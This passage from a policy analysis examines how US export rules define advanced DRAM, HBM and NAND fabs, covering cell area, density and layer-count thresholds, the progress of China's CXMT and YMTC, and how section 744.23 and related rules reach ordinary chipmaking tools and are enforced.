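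Process names are no more reliable for DRAM than for logic. In an article on the same teardown, Li calls CXMT's previous process 17 nanometers in one place and 18 in another. Either figure would have met the 2022 test, but the limit was 18, so a discrepancy between 18 and 19 would have changed the result.

### Stacks and through-silicon vias

To make a through-silicon via, a fab etches a hole through the die and fills it with metal, usually copper. HBM needs many of these vias because it sends data over 1,024 or more parallel connections and the upper dies get their power through the lower ones.

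The density test covers HBM because BIS measures a stack by its footprint. For example, a stack of eight dies might hold 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits, and measure about 11 millimeters on each side. Its density is 192 ÷ 121, or about 1.6 gigabits per square millimeter, which is about eight times the current limit. Each die holds 24 gigabits on the same area, so its density is about 0.198, just under the limit. An HBM die is less dense than an ordinary DRAM die from the same process because the vias and extra data connections take up space.

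A fab could therefore make HBM dies that fall below the density limit and send them to another company for stacking. Dies made on an older process would not meet the cell area test either. Samsung, for example, made its 2016 HBM2 on a 20-nanometer process, for which Choe's comparison implies a cell area of about 0.0033 square micrometers. Each die held 8 gigabits on about 92 square millimeters, a density of 0.09 gigabits per square millimeter. Under the current definition, such a die on its own would count as advanced only because of its vias. Samsung said it had more than 5,000, over 36 times as many as in the company's stacked memory for servers.

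BIS presumably added the via count for this reason, although it said only that it wanted to catch every DRAM chip it had intended to cover. The vias are part of the die, so the test applies to the fab that makes the die, no matter who does the stacking. If Samsung's comparison is typical, the limit of 3,000 also falls in a wide gap between stacked server memory, which has fewer than 200 vias per die, and HBM, which has thousands. A designer could stay below the limit by removing some of the vias that carry power, but the stack would probably have to run more slowly. Newer generations of HBM have more data connections, which puts them further above the limit.

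CXMT's HBM may be closer to the via threshold. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), from a Hungarian hardware news site, gives 3,000 vias per layer for the company's first HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. The definition requires more than 3,000, so a die with exactly 3,000 would not qualify. The figure is probably rounded, and no other source confirms it. CXMT's stack would count as advanced by density in any case, and its dies would also count by cell area if CXMT makes them on the G3 or G4 process.

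Density is calculated from footprint, so if a stack sits inside a package, BIS divides its capacity by the area of the package, which the manufacturer can choose. The 24-gigabyte HBM stack would need a package of 960 square millimeters to come down to the limit of 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, and a package that large would be useless beside a processor. But a single 16-gigabit G4 die needs only 80 square millimeters, and packages for computer memory are often larger than that. On a literal reading, CXMT's computer memory could therefore fall below the density limit once packaged. Its cell area, which packaging does not change, would still make it advanced.

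Stacks of old dies can also exceed the limit. Four of CXMT's original 22-nanometer dies in a package of 110 square millimeters would have a density of 32 ÷ 110, or 0.29 gigabits per square millimeter. Phones have used stacked memory for years, so the density test covers many products that have nothing to do with AI. It is less clear whether a fab that makes only the old dies would count as advanced because another company stacks them. BIS could settle this by applying the density test to stacks only if their dies also have at least a certain number of vias. This would still cover HBM but exclude phone memory, whose dies usually connect through wires at their edges.

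BIS restricts sales of finished HBM stacks through a separate entry, 3A090.c, which measures how quickly they move data.

### CXMT's position in late 2026

The current threshold is old by the standards of the leading DRAM makers, so nearly any new computer memory chip from a major manufacturer now counts as advanced. Samsung was mass-producing 18-nanometer DRAM by 2017, and by the time TechInsights examined CXMT's G4 chip, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were making chips with 12-to-14-nanometer features. TechInsights put CXMT about three years behind the leaders, who began mass-producing 16-gigabit chips of the same type in 2021.

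CXMT has continued to develop its DRAM since then. The South China Morning Post reports that it sells 24-gigabit dies, while the leading companies sell 32-gigabit ones. According to Li, CXMT planned to finish developing a 15-nanometer process in 2025 and begin mass production in late 2026. A worldwide memory shortage has made the company much more profitable, and Wang (2026) notes in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that this gives it more money to expand into HBM and next-generation phone memory.

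HBM is harder for CXMT to make than ordinary DRAM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers of AI chips and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

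Much of the loss seems to come before stacking. HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for the later steps, or 21 percent overall. If the later losses were spread evenly over a stack of eight dies, each die would be stacked successfully about 96 percent of the time (0.96 to the power of 8 is 0.72). On these figures, CXMT would gain more from improving its dies than its stacking, though the site is a weak source for such a detailed breakdown.

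CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E production despite poor yields because Chinese AI companies can't get enough memory, according to Hess (2026) in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. Hess adds that CXMT is trying to expand while it faces restrictions on importing critical equipment. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name but had not said who made it.

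The DRAM definition treats a fab that makes laptop memory as advanced, which can seem too broad. The best justification is that HBM uses essentially the same cells as ordinary DRAM. A manufacturer that can make good 16-nanometer laptop memory has already learned how to make the cells, though it still has to learn how to add thousands of vias and stack the dies. BIS could cover only HBM by using the via count alone, but suppliers could then equip a fab for laptop memory without an end-use license, and the fab could add the vias later.

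### Vertical-channel and three-dimensional DRAM

Manufacturers are running out of ways to shrink the 6F² cell. TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* predicts that they will need new kinds of cell from around 2028. The current definition would work better for some of these than for others.

In vertical-channel DRAM, the simplest case, the transistor stands upright beneath the capacitor, so the cell can shrink to 2F by 2F, or 4F². Its area falls below 0.0026 square micrometers at a half-pitch of 25.5 nanometers, so a fab could count as advanced while printing much coarser lines than CXMT does today. A half-pitch of 22.3 nanometers would be enough to match the area of CXMT's G4 cell. Neither of these vertical-channel chips would have been advanced under the 2022 definition. The switch to cell area has therefore solved the problem of new layouts that BIS described in December 2024, at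 least for cells that lie in a single layer.

Manufacturers may also move the amplifiers and other circuits onto a second wafer and bond it to the first, so that the cells can fill almost the whole die. Even CXMT's original cell of 0.0045 square micrometers could then reach a density of 0.207, slightly above the limit. A fab with quite old lithography machines might therefore count as advanced because it bonds wafers well. That seems reasonable, since its chips would hold as much per square millimeter as chips with much smaller cells.

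Three-dimensional DRAM is harder to classify. In the usual proposal, the fab turns each cell on its side and builds many layers of cells within one die, much as NAND makers do. A capacitor lying flat covers far more area than one standing upright. If each cell covers 100 by 500 nanometers, or 0.05 square micrometers, it is 19 times the limit on cell area, and the chip would count as very old under the area test. The die also doesn't need through-silicon vias, because the fab makes all the layers on one piece of silicon.

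Only the density test could cover such a chip. If cells filled half of the die, each layer would add about 0.0093 gigabits per square millimeter, and the chip would exceed 0.20 at 22 layers. A commercial product would almost certainly have more layers, because it would have to compete with single-layer chips that are already well above 0.20. An experimental line making ten-layer chips would not count as advanced, even though the fab would be learning the most difficult part of the process. BIS could fix this by adding a test for DRAM with more than one layer of cells per die, similar to the architecture test for logic.

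Some proposed cells would also make the cell area ambiguous. TechInsights mentions one with two transistors and no capacitor, which holds its charge on the gate of one of the transistors. Such cells usually have separate lines for reading and writing. BIS's formula multiplies one wordline dimension by one bitline dimension but doesn't specify which lines to use when a cell has two of each. The density test would still work, because it requires only the chip's capacity and area.

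## NAND flash: counting 128 layers

Three-dimensional DRAM is still in development, but manufacturers have built NAND flash in layers since 2013. Before that, they kept shrinking its cells until this stopped working at around 15 nanometers. A cell that small holds so few electrons that losing a handful can change the stored value, and its charge disturbs the cells beside it. So manufacturers went back to larger cells and stacked them.

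The fab first deposits dozens or hundreds of films, alternating between an insulator and a placeholder material. It then etches holes roughly 100 nanometers wide through the whole stack and lines them with a film that traps charge and a thin tube of silicon that carries current. Finally, it cuts long slits beside the holes, dissolves the placeholder through the slits, and fills the gaps with metal. Each metal film is a wordline, and each point where a hole passes through a wordline is a memory cell.

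One printed pattern of holes creates the cells in every layer. Choe (2023), in *YMTC 232L Xtacking3.0*, compares four generations of chips from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest NAND maker. The bitlines are 39 nanometers apart in all four, from the 32-layer chip to the 232-layer one. Each cell's footprint grew slightly, from 0.018 to 0.021 square micrometers, which is eight times the current area limit for DRAM. But density rose from 0.84 to 15.03 gigabits per square millimeter, mostly because of the extra layers.

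The difficulty moved to etching and deposition. The holes in YMTC's chips deepened from 2.7 to 12 micrometers, about 120 times their width. They have to stay almost equally wide all the way down because the width affects how each cell behaves. Deposition tools must then coat the walls evenly to the bottom. Toolmakers now sell machines that etch at very low temperatures to go deeper in one pass. Choe notes that 3D NAND doesn't need EUV lithography, whereas future logic and DRAM do, so BIS used the number of layers to define advanced NAND.

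### Where the line fell in October 2022

The NAND threshold is easy to get wrong because it covers chips with 128 layers or more, while the thresholds in nanometers cover chips at or below a given size. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing on the new rule, Kendler (2022) gave the threshold correctly but later told exporters that the control applied "at or below the specified level for NAND". Taken literally, that would have restricted older chips with fewer layers and left newer chips with more layers uncontrolled.

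By then YMTC was already selling 128-layer chips. Before the end of the year, TechInsights found YMTC's 232-layer chip in a consumer drive, the first chip with more than 200 layers it had seen on the market. Micron was just starting to ship 232-layer chips, while Samsung and SK Hynix were selling 176-layer chips and working on their successors. Of the large manufacturers, only Japan's Kioxia still had a main product below the 128-layer threshold, at 112 layers.

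BIS set the threshold at 128 layers, a generation that China's leading NAND maker, YMTC, had already reached. It also added YMTC to the Entity List in 2022, so the company's suppliers need a license regardless of how many layers its chips have. Since then the layer count has mattered more for other fabs in China, including Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian. Radar Digital's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade factories in China as YMTC advances* (2026) reports that both companies are upgrading to as many as 286 layers under US licenses.

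### Which layers count

The definition doesn't specify which layers to count. Some gate layers store no data and instead switch a column of cells on and off or act as buffers at the ends of the stack. Choe counted 141 gates in YMTC's 128-layer chip and 253 in the 232-layer one. At the 128-layer chip's ratio of gates to active layers, a chip with 117 active layers would have about 129 gates, so it would be advanced only if every gate counted. If insulating films counted too, even YMTC's 64-layer chip, with 73 gates, would have about 146 layers.

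BIS almost certainly means active layers, because the industry names its products by active layer count and 128 layers was one generation. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron went from 92 or 96 layers to 128, and YMTC went from 64 to 128, so few chips would be classified differently under another count. BIS could still clarify the term by adding one sentence.

Many manufacturers also build the stack in parts, called decks. They deposit and etch one deck, then build the next on top and line up its holes with those below. Tan (2023), in *Comparison*, measured 128-layer chips from four companies. Samsung etched all 128 layers in a single deck 6.6 micrometers high. YMTC used two decks with a combined height of 8.5 micrometers. Each was a little over 4 micrometers high, almost the same as the single deck in YMTC's 64-layer chip. YMTC therefore doubled its layer count without etching much deeper at a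 time, though it had to learn to align the decks. The legal test treats both companies' chips the same, although Samsung's etching was considerably more demanding.

Wafer bonding makes the layers even harder to count. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two face to face so that the circuits don't take up space beside the memory. In this method, which YMTC calls Xtacking, copper pads on the two surfaces fuse when heated. On the 232-layer chip, the pads are 0.8 micrometers apart, and Yole Group found them misaligned by 22 nanometers. The control wafer adds no memory layers, so this design causes no legal problem by itself. But if a fab bonded two memory wafers with 100 layers each, it could plausibly describe the result as one 200-layer chip or two 100-layer chips.

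The CHIPS Act subsidy rules avoid this question. They also set the limit for legacy NAND at 128 layers, but under the text in the eCFR, a chip made by directly attaching wafers is not legacy, whatever its layer count. YMTC's bonded 64-layer chip is therefore not legacy under the subsidy rules, even though the export definition does not count it as advanced.

### Equal layers, unequal chips

The table shows that a chip's layer count is only loosely related to how much data it can hold. The last column gives density divided by the number of bits per cell.

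| Chip | Active layers | Bits per cell | Density (Gb/mm²) | Cells per mm² (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 128 | 3 | 6.96 | 2.5 |
| Micron | 128 | 3 | 7.75 | 2.8 |
| SK Hynix | 128 | 3 | 8.13 | 2.9 |
| YMTC | 128 | 3 | 8.47 | 3.0 |
| YMTC, Xtacking 4.0 | about 160 | 3 | 12.66 | 4.5 |
| Micron | 176 | 3 | 10.27 | 3.7 |
| Micron | 176 | 4 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| YMTC | 232 | 3 | 15.03 | 5.4 |
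| YMTC | 232 | 4 | 19.8 | 5.3 |

YMTC's 128-layer chip stores 22 percent more data per square millimeter than Samsung's. Samsung's layers were the thinnest of the four, but its control circuits sat beside the memory, while Micron and SK Hynix had put theirs underneath. Tan observes that Samsung didn't move its circuits under the memory until its 176-layer chip.

The number of bits per cell makes a larger difference. A three-bit cell has to hold one of eight distinguishable amounts of charge, and a four-bit cell one of sixteen, so the four-bit cell is slower to write and wears out sooner. Micron's 176-layer four-bit chip is almost as dense as YMTC's 232-layer three-bit chip.

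YMTC has also made a denser chip by improving the layout. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* describes a chip that has some 70 fewer layers than the 232-layer one but fits more columns of cells between the slits. It is denser than all three rivals' three-bit 176-layer chips. Scaled down to 127 layers, the same design would hold about 9.9 gigabits per square millimeter, more than any 128-layer chip in the table, but would not count as advanced.

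The main weakness of the NAND test is that a fab can avoid it by leaving out one layer in 128, losing less than 1 percent of its capacity. A logic fab has no equivalent option, because it can't leave out part of a fin. No NAND fab is known to have done this, probably because YMTC would remain on the Entity List regardless.

BIS could replace the layer count with a limit on cells per square millimeter. This would work better than a limit on bit density, the measure it switched to for DRAM, because bit density also depends on how many bits the designer puts in each cell. YMTC's two 232-layer chips differ by 28 to 32 percent in bit density, depending on how the area is measured, but by only a few percent in cell density. A limit of about 2.5 billion cells per square millimeter would have covered all four 128-layer chips, and a fab with a dense enough layout could not escape it by removing a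 layer.

### What YMTC has made since

YMTC has kept up with the leaders despite the controls. In early 2025 it was shipping a three-bit chip with a density of about 20.5 gigabits per square millimeter, according to heise online's *YMTC*. The number of layers is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers* gives 232, whereas heise online gives TechInsights' label, "2yyL", which means only a second generation with at least 200 layers. Anyone who knows a chip's capacity and die size can calculate its density, but counting its layers requires laboratory analysis.

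Tom's Hardware listed the layer counts of the newest chips from YMTC's rivals as 218 for Kioxia, 276 for Micron, about 290 for Samsung and 321 for SK Hynix. Kioxia's chip had the fewest layers and reached 22.9 gigabits per square millimeter in a version that stores four bits per cell. The 128-layer threshold is now about 40 percent of SK Hynix's count and covers practically every new NAND chip from a major manufacturer.

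YMTC is also selling far more. It had 14 percent of worldwide NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by 임 (2026) in *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*. Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, adds that YMTC's product mix has more advanced layer counts than SK Hynix's.

YMTC's two existing fabs process around 200,000 wafers a month and run at about 98 percent of capacity. A third should start up at the end of 2026 and add 50,000 wafers a month by 2027. Evertiq (2026), citing Reuters, reports that YMTC plans three new fabs, including this one, each with an eventual capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. That would raise its output to two and a half times the present level.

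The new fabs will rely much more on Chinese machines. 임 puts the present share at about 20 percent in YMTC's first two fabs, while Tom's Hardware gives around 45 percent for the company. The lower figure fits better with Tom's Hardware's remark that YMTC equipped those fabs largely with Western tools before the 2022 controls, but the two figures may measure different things. Across fabs in China, Chinese machines made up roughly 35 percent of the tools installed in 2025, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

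Chinese equipment makes up more than half of the total in YMTC's third fab, including critical tools for stacking the layers, Reuters reports. YMTC aims for 60 to 70 percent in its fourth fab, which will make chips with more than 300 layers. It has not placed formal orders, and construction should begin in 2027, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026).

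These are plans, and even a working Chinese etching machine may spoil more wafers than the one it replaces. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, reports that advanced NAND production still depends on foreign equipment. But NAND makers don't need EUV machines, so Chinese toolmakers have less to replace than they do for logic chips.

### Why control NAND at all

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first rule, Kendler said the three types of chip had the most national security applications and could support human rights abuses. The examples that followed, such as faster military decisions and signals intelligence, concerned AI and mentioned only logic chips. In 2023 BIS added that advanced weapon systems need memory to store large amounts of data.

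One commenter objected that companies sell NAND so widely that there was no security reason to keep US equipment out of Chinese NAND fabs, and that US toolmakers would lose business. BIS replied that the 128-layer threshold separates chips that are easy to buy on the open market from those that raise concerns. By October 2023 that was a poor answer, because a Chinese consumer drive that had gone on sale in July contained the four-bit 232-layer chip described in TechInsights' *China Does It Again*.

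NAND also limits AI less than logic or DRAM does. An AI processor reads and writes its high-bandwidth memory constantly, while NAND drives mainly supply training data and save copies of the model. A data center can make up for older NAND by installing more of it. YMTC's 64-layer chips need 3.4 times as much silicon as its 232-layer chips for the same capacity, so the drives cost more and take up more space, but training need not be much slower if enough drives work in parallel.

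China already makes 3D NAND in volume, so restricting new fabs would at most make storage more expensive. The chips do matter for AI. TechInsights calls them an essential component, and YMTC intends its fourth fab mainly for AI data centers.

A better argument for controlling NAND fabs is that their skills carry over to HBM. Memory makers expect to need direct bonding for taller HBM stacks, and YMTC has years of experience with it. But layer count is a bad measure of that skill, since YMTC was already bonding wafers at 64 layers.

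The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to give NAND a lower priority than logic and DRAM. In January 2025 it extended its controls on certain foreign-made tools to any facility in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, but left out NAND. It gave no reason, saying only that this was its decision "at this time". Under this provision, an etching machine made abroad can therefore need a US license if it is going to a Chinese DRAM fab, but not if it is going to one that makes 300-layer NAND.

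## How the definition of an advanced fab reaches tools that are not listed

An etching machine that meets none of the strict parameters on the control list can still need a US license because of where the buyer will install it. Many of the machines in a fab fall outside those parameters. Between 2016 and 2020, the Chinese foundry SMIC bought 180 tools for about $1.4 billion from Applied Materials, one of the largest US makers of chipmaking equipment. Most of them went to China without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). Some fell under 3B991, an entry for ordinary chipmaking equipment that exporters could normally send to China freely. Others had no entry, a status called EAR99. BIS now restricts both kinds through the definition of an advanced fab.

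### How section 744.23 works

Section 744.23 requires a seller to get a license for any item, whether a machine, a valve or a drum of solvent, if the seller knows that three conditions are met. The item must be subject to US export jurisdiction, as anything shipped from the United States is. It must be for use in developing or making chips at a facility in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China, and that facility must make advanced-node chips.

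Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, an item needs a license if it will be used in chip production at a facility where advanced production takes place, even if the seller doesn't know which chips it will help make. If a building contains a 28-nanometer line and a 14-nanometer line, a machine for the 28-nanometer line needs a license too.

The license requirement is narrower when the seller knows that a facility makes chips but not whether they are advanced. It then covers only equipment, materials, software and technology listed in the electronics category of the control list. An etching tool under 3B991 needs a license, but an EAR99 valve doesn't. The tool wouldn't need one if the seller knew that the fab wasn't advanced, so toolmakers have a good reason to find out what their customers make. A valve seller might prefer not to ask, because the valve would need a license if the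 seller knew that the fab was advanced, but BIS doesn't accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

Section 744.23 also covers work outside the fab. Chip design software needs a license if the seller knows that the customer will use it to design advanced chips for production in China. Any item on the control list also needs a license if it is for developing or making chipmaking equipment there, so a US company needs one to supply listed parts to a Chinese company that builds etching machines. Testing and packaging don't count as production if they don't change the chip's technology level. Stacking DRAM dies into HBM could be a difficult case, since it raises the density that BIS uses to define advanced DRAM. Companies that are unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

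BIS applies a presumption of denial to buyers headquartered in China, except where an unrestricted foreign product does the same job. This exception could matter a lot for ordinary tools, because Japanese companies also make many of them.

### One etching tool, three orders

Suppose a US company sells an etching tool that falls under 3B991, and three Chinese fabs order it. None of them is on the Entity List.

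Fab A makes only planar 28-nanometer chips, in a standalone building. The seller's engineers have worked inside and know what it produces. The seller can ship the tool without a license.

Fab B makes the same chips as Fab A, but an enclosed bridge connects it to a building where its owner makes 14-nanometer chips with fins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards each building as a separate facility, but in December 2024 it added warning sign 27 to its guidance for exporters, which applies when a connection between buildings allows chip production to run across them. The seller must then treat both buildings as one advanced facility unless it can demonstrate, by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, that Fab B does no advanced production. Otherwise the seller needs a license, which BIS would probably refuse.

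Fab C declares that it makes planar 28-nanometer chips, but it wants the tool set up to cut fins, which planar chips don't have. Warning sign 20 applies when a fab that is not advanced orders equipment designed for advanced production. BIS gives listed tools as its example, so an ordinary etching tool in its standard form probably wouldn't trigger the warning, but here the mismatch comes from how Fab C wants to use the tool. There may be an innocent explanation, since some power chips also need narrow trenches. The seller has to look for one before shipping, and if it finds none, it should apply for a license or ask BIS for guidance. If it ships anyway, BIS can argue that it had reason to know about advanced production.

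If Fab A's owner set up its own tool a year later to cut fins, the seller would have to stop and investigate only once it learned of the change, for example when the owner asked for service or spare parts.

### US persons and tools made abroad

A parallel restriction, in section 744.6, applies to people and companies instead of goods. US persons (citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States) need a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, for example by arranging a shipment or servicing a machine. They need one even if the machine is outside US jurisdiction. Days after the rule appeared in October 2022, the Dutch lithography company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. The restriction now mainly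 affects US companies and Americans who work for Chinese companies.

This left a way around the controls for tools made outside the United States. Normally, a foreign-made machine going to China comes under US jurisdiction if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled US content. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that US toolmakers could supply even advanced Chinese fabs from their factories in Malaysia and Singapore, as long as no US persons took part.

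BIS responded five weeks later with two foreign direct product rules. One covers certain tools on the strict part of the control list, wherever in China they are going. The other also covers ordinary tools under 3B991, but at first it applied only to 16 companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Under both rules, a foreign-made tool comes under US jurisdiction if it was made with certain US technology or software, or with certain equipment based on US technology, or if it contains a part made with such equipment.

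Computer chips are the most important of these parts. BIS found that US tools are so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume they were used to make any chip (warning sign 26). Modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, so nearly any of them can qualify. For these rules, BIS also removed the 25 percent allowance for machines that contain certain US-origin chips.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Footnote 5 rule to all advanced logic and DRAM facilities, so the definition of an advanced fab now also determines whether ordinary tools made abroad need a US license. But BIS exempted most shipments from a group of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that those governments can control the tools themselves.

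The table shows the result for an ordinary etching tool if the buyer is not on the Entity List, no US persons take part in the foreign sales, and the foreign-made tools fall below the 25 percent limit.

| Seller | 28-nanometer fab | Advanced logic or DRAM fab | Advanced NAND fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company, shipping from the United States | No US license | US license | US license |
| US company's factory in Malaysia | No US license | US license | No US license |
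| Japanese company, shipping from Japan | No US license | No US license | No US license |

McGuire (2025) told the US House Foreign Affairs Committee that the gaps between US and allied controls are some of the most significant in the system. If Japan sells an etching tool that the United States refuses to sell, the fab still gets its machine and the US company loses the business. McGuire proposed suspending the exemptions until the allies adopt fully matching restrictions. But with the exemptions suspended, BIS would be restricting an ally's exports against that government's wishes, and Patel and colleagues expected a similar proposal, to abolish the 25 percent allowance, to do serious diplomatic harm.

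### What a seller can know about a building

The main weakness of section 744.23 is that it relies on the seller knowing what happens inside a customer's building, while much of the equipment is equally useful for ordinary and advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*, ion implanters, which shoot atoms into the silicon, are just as important for older logic chips as for new ones. A fab with a real 28-nanometer business can therefore give a truthful reason for ordering almost any of these machines.

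The best-known dispute concerns two SMIC buildings. According to Patel and colleagues, an automated overhead track carries wafers between them, so they are effectively one fab. One building was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic, while the other could import tools because it officially ran only older processes. SMIC could misuse an imported tool without moving it, by sending advanced wafers over for a single etching step and bringing them back. The track gave SMIC the means to do this, but Patel and colleagues inferred that the buildings shared tools and did not document it.

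Warning sign 27 applies directly to this arrangement, but not to buildings that merely stand near each other, such as the unlisted fabs that Patel and colleagues described going up beside or across the street from listed ones. Two other warning signs that BIS added could help in those cases. Number 24 applies if a new customer shares managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List, and number 25 applies if the new customer orders something designed for a former customer that is now on the list. Both depend on the seller recognizing the people or the order, so they work best for large toolmakers that have served the Chinese industry for years.

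A customer can also take delivery at a warehouse and decide later where to install the machine. BIS doesn't require a new license to move the machine from the warehouse to the fab that was originally intended to use it. Sending it to a different fab is a new transfer and may need a new license. Toolmakers usually install complex machines themselves, so they would often notice a change of fab, but a distributor might not. Under warning sign 21, an order from a distributor with no factory is a reason to ask who will use the machine.

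Patel and colleagues concluded that the government should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that it can't control how they use a machine once it arrives. This is probably too pessimistic about the largest and most complicated tools, which need regular attention from the supplier, but it is closer to the truth for ordinary etching and deposition tools. If BIS acted on this conclusion, however, it would have to restrict sales to the 28-nanometer fabs it has deliberately left alone, since it could no longer distinguish them from the others.

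### Naming the buyers

BIS supported the companies' request to name the advanced fabs, and in December 2024 it added 140 entries to the Entity List, mostly Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and investors. To identify a listed company, a seller only has to check its name against the list. The chip production rule in section 744.23 no longer applies to companies listed with a Footnote 5 designation, because their listing already requires a license.

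This answered only part of the request. The list mostly names companies, but the rule concerns buildings. BIS also made clear that exporters must still watch for warning signs at companies it has not named, so they can't treat a fab's absence from the list as permission to sell.

The enforcement cases of 2026 show how much easier it is to enforce controls on a named company than controls that depend on the definition of an advanced fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Applied Materials by letter in September 2020 that it needed a license to send certain items to SMIC, and added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials partly built ion implanters in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and had them sent on to SMIC without a license. BIS counted 56 shipments or attempted shipments up to July 2022, worth about $126 million, all of equipment classified under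 3B991. The company agreed to pay $252 million, which BIS said was the maximum the law allows.

BIS has also pursued cases over much smaller items. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape* describes a $1.5 million settlement with Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai business had a role in transferring more than 800 items to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. The items included flowmeters and pressure transmitters for building a fab. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that Coastal PVA Technology settled a case in April 2026 over EAR99 items for listed Chinese companies. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, found that almost every case in this series involved SMIC.

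In all three cases BIS relied on who the customer was and didn't have to establish what any SMIC building was making. This doesn't prove that section 744.23 is unenforceable, since the Applied Materials shipments, for instance, ended three months before BIS created its advanced-chip provisions. But a case under section 744.23 would need evidence of what the fab was producing and what the seller knew about it, and both are harder to get than a shipping address.

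Listing companies by name also has a weakness, because a listed company can set up a subsidiary that is not on the list. Applied Materials kept shipping to unlisted SMIC affiliates after 2020, and BIS didn't charge it for those sales. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until January 10, 2027.

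Section 744.23 also allows BIS to tell a company privately, by letter, that sales to a certain customer need a license because of the risk of advanced production. In April 2026, Freifeld reported for Reuters that at least a handful of equipment companies had received letters about two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. US officials believed the facilities might make China's most sophisticated chips. BTW Media, a trade site, identified them as Fab 6 and the unfinished Fab 8A in Shanghai.

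Fab 6 had been known for 28- and 22-nanometer chips, so a toolmaker might have sold to it without a license. According to Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China's Hua Hong*, research on 7-nanometer chips began there in 2025, with a target of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. A letter lets BIS act on such information without writing a new rule, and the recipient no longer has to judge whether the fab is advanced. But other sellers may not know about the letter, and the regulation still holds them responsible for what they know or should know. The proposed MATCH Act would rely less on such judgments by using countrywide bans and named companies.

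### The exception for restricted fabs

License Exception RFF (Restricted Fabrication Facility), introduced in December 2024 for restricted fabs that make only ordinary chips, applies only to companies whose Entity List entry mentions it. It doesn't cover the stricter tool entries, such as 3B001 and 3B002, or allow servicing of many of the advanced tools that a fab already owns. It also doesn't override section 744.23, so a fab that starts making advanced chips loses the exception.

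The notice sent 45 days before shipping lists the buyer's name and address, a description of the items, the price and the expected date. The exporter must make the annual confirmation and also report the installation within 30 days. If it learns that the fab has begun using the equipment for advanced chips, it must notify BIS within one business day. BIS expected about 306 advance notices and 102 annual confirmations a year.

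These duties are stricter than section 744.23 in that the exporter has to keep checking after the sale, so it can't ignore a machine that the fab later converts. BIS also gets a record of where each machine went. But the annual confirmation comes from a company that wants to keep its customer, and its reliability is limited by that company's access to the production line.

### Fabs owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

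The definition of an advanced fab applies regardless of who owns the fab, so it covers Samsung's NAND fab in Xi'an, SK Hynix's NAND fab in Dalian and DRAM fab in Wuxi, and the fab in Nanjing where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 16- and 28-nanometer chips. For several years these companies avoided most of the consequences through "validated end-user" status, which let approved fabs receive US equipment without a license for each shipment.

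The Commerce Department expanded SK Hynix's status in 2023 but revoked it at the end of 2025, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). The department replaced it with yearly licenses that limit quantities and cover certain equipment, but not equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. Samsung also needs yearly licenses for US tools, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026). TSMC received a one-year license for Nanjing at the start of 2026.

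Under section 744.23 as it stood in 2025, license officers were to presume approval for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries and territories, including South Korea and Taiwan. But Commerce announced in August 2025 that it did not intend to license equipment for expanding or upgrading these fabs. Its officials now have to separate maintenance from upgrades and expansion, and the 128-layer threshold does not help them do so. A new etching tool that replaces a worn-out one may also cut deeper holes, which would allow the fab to add layers.

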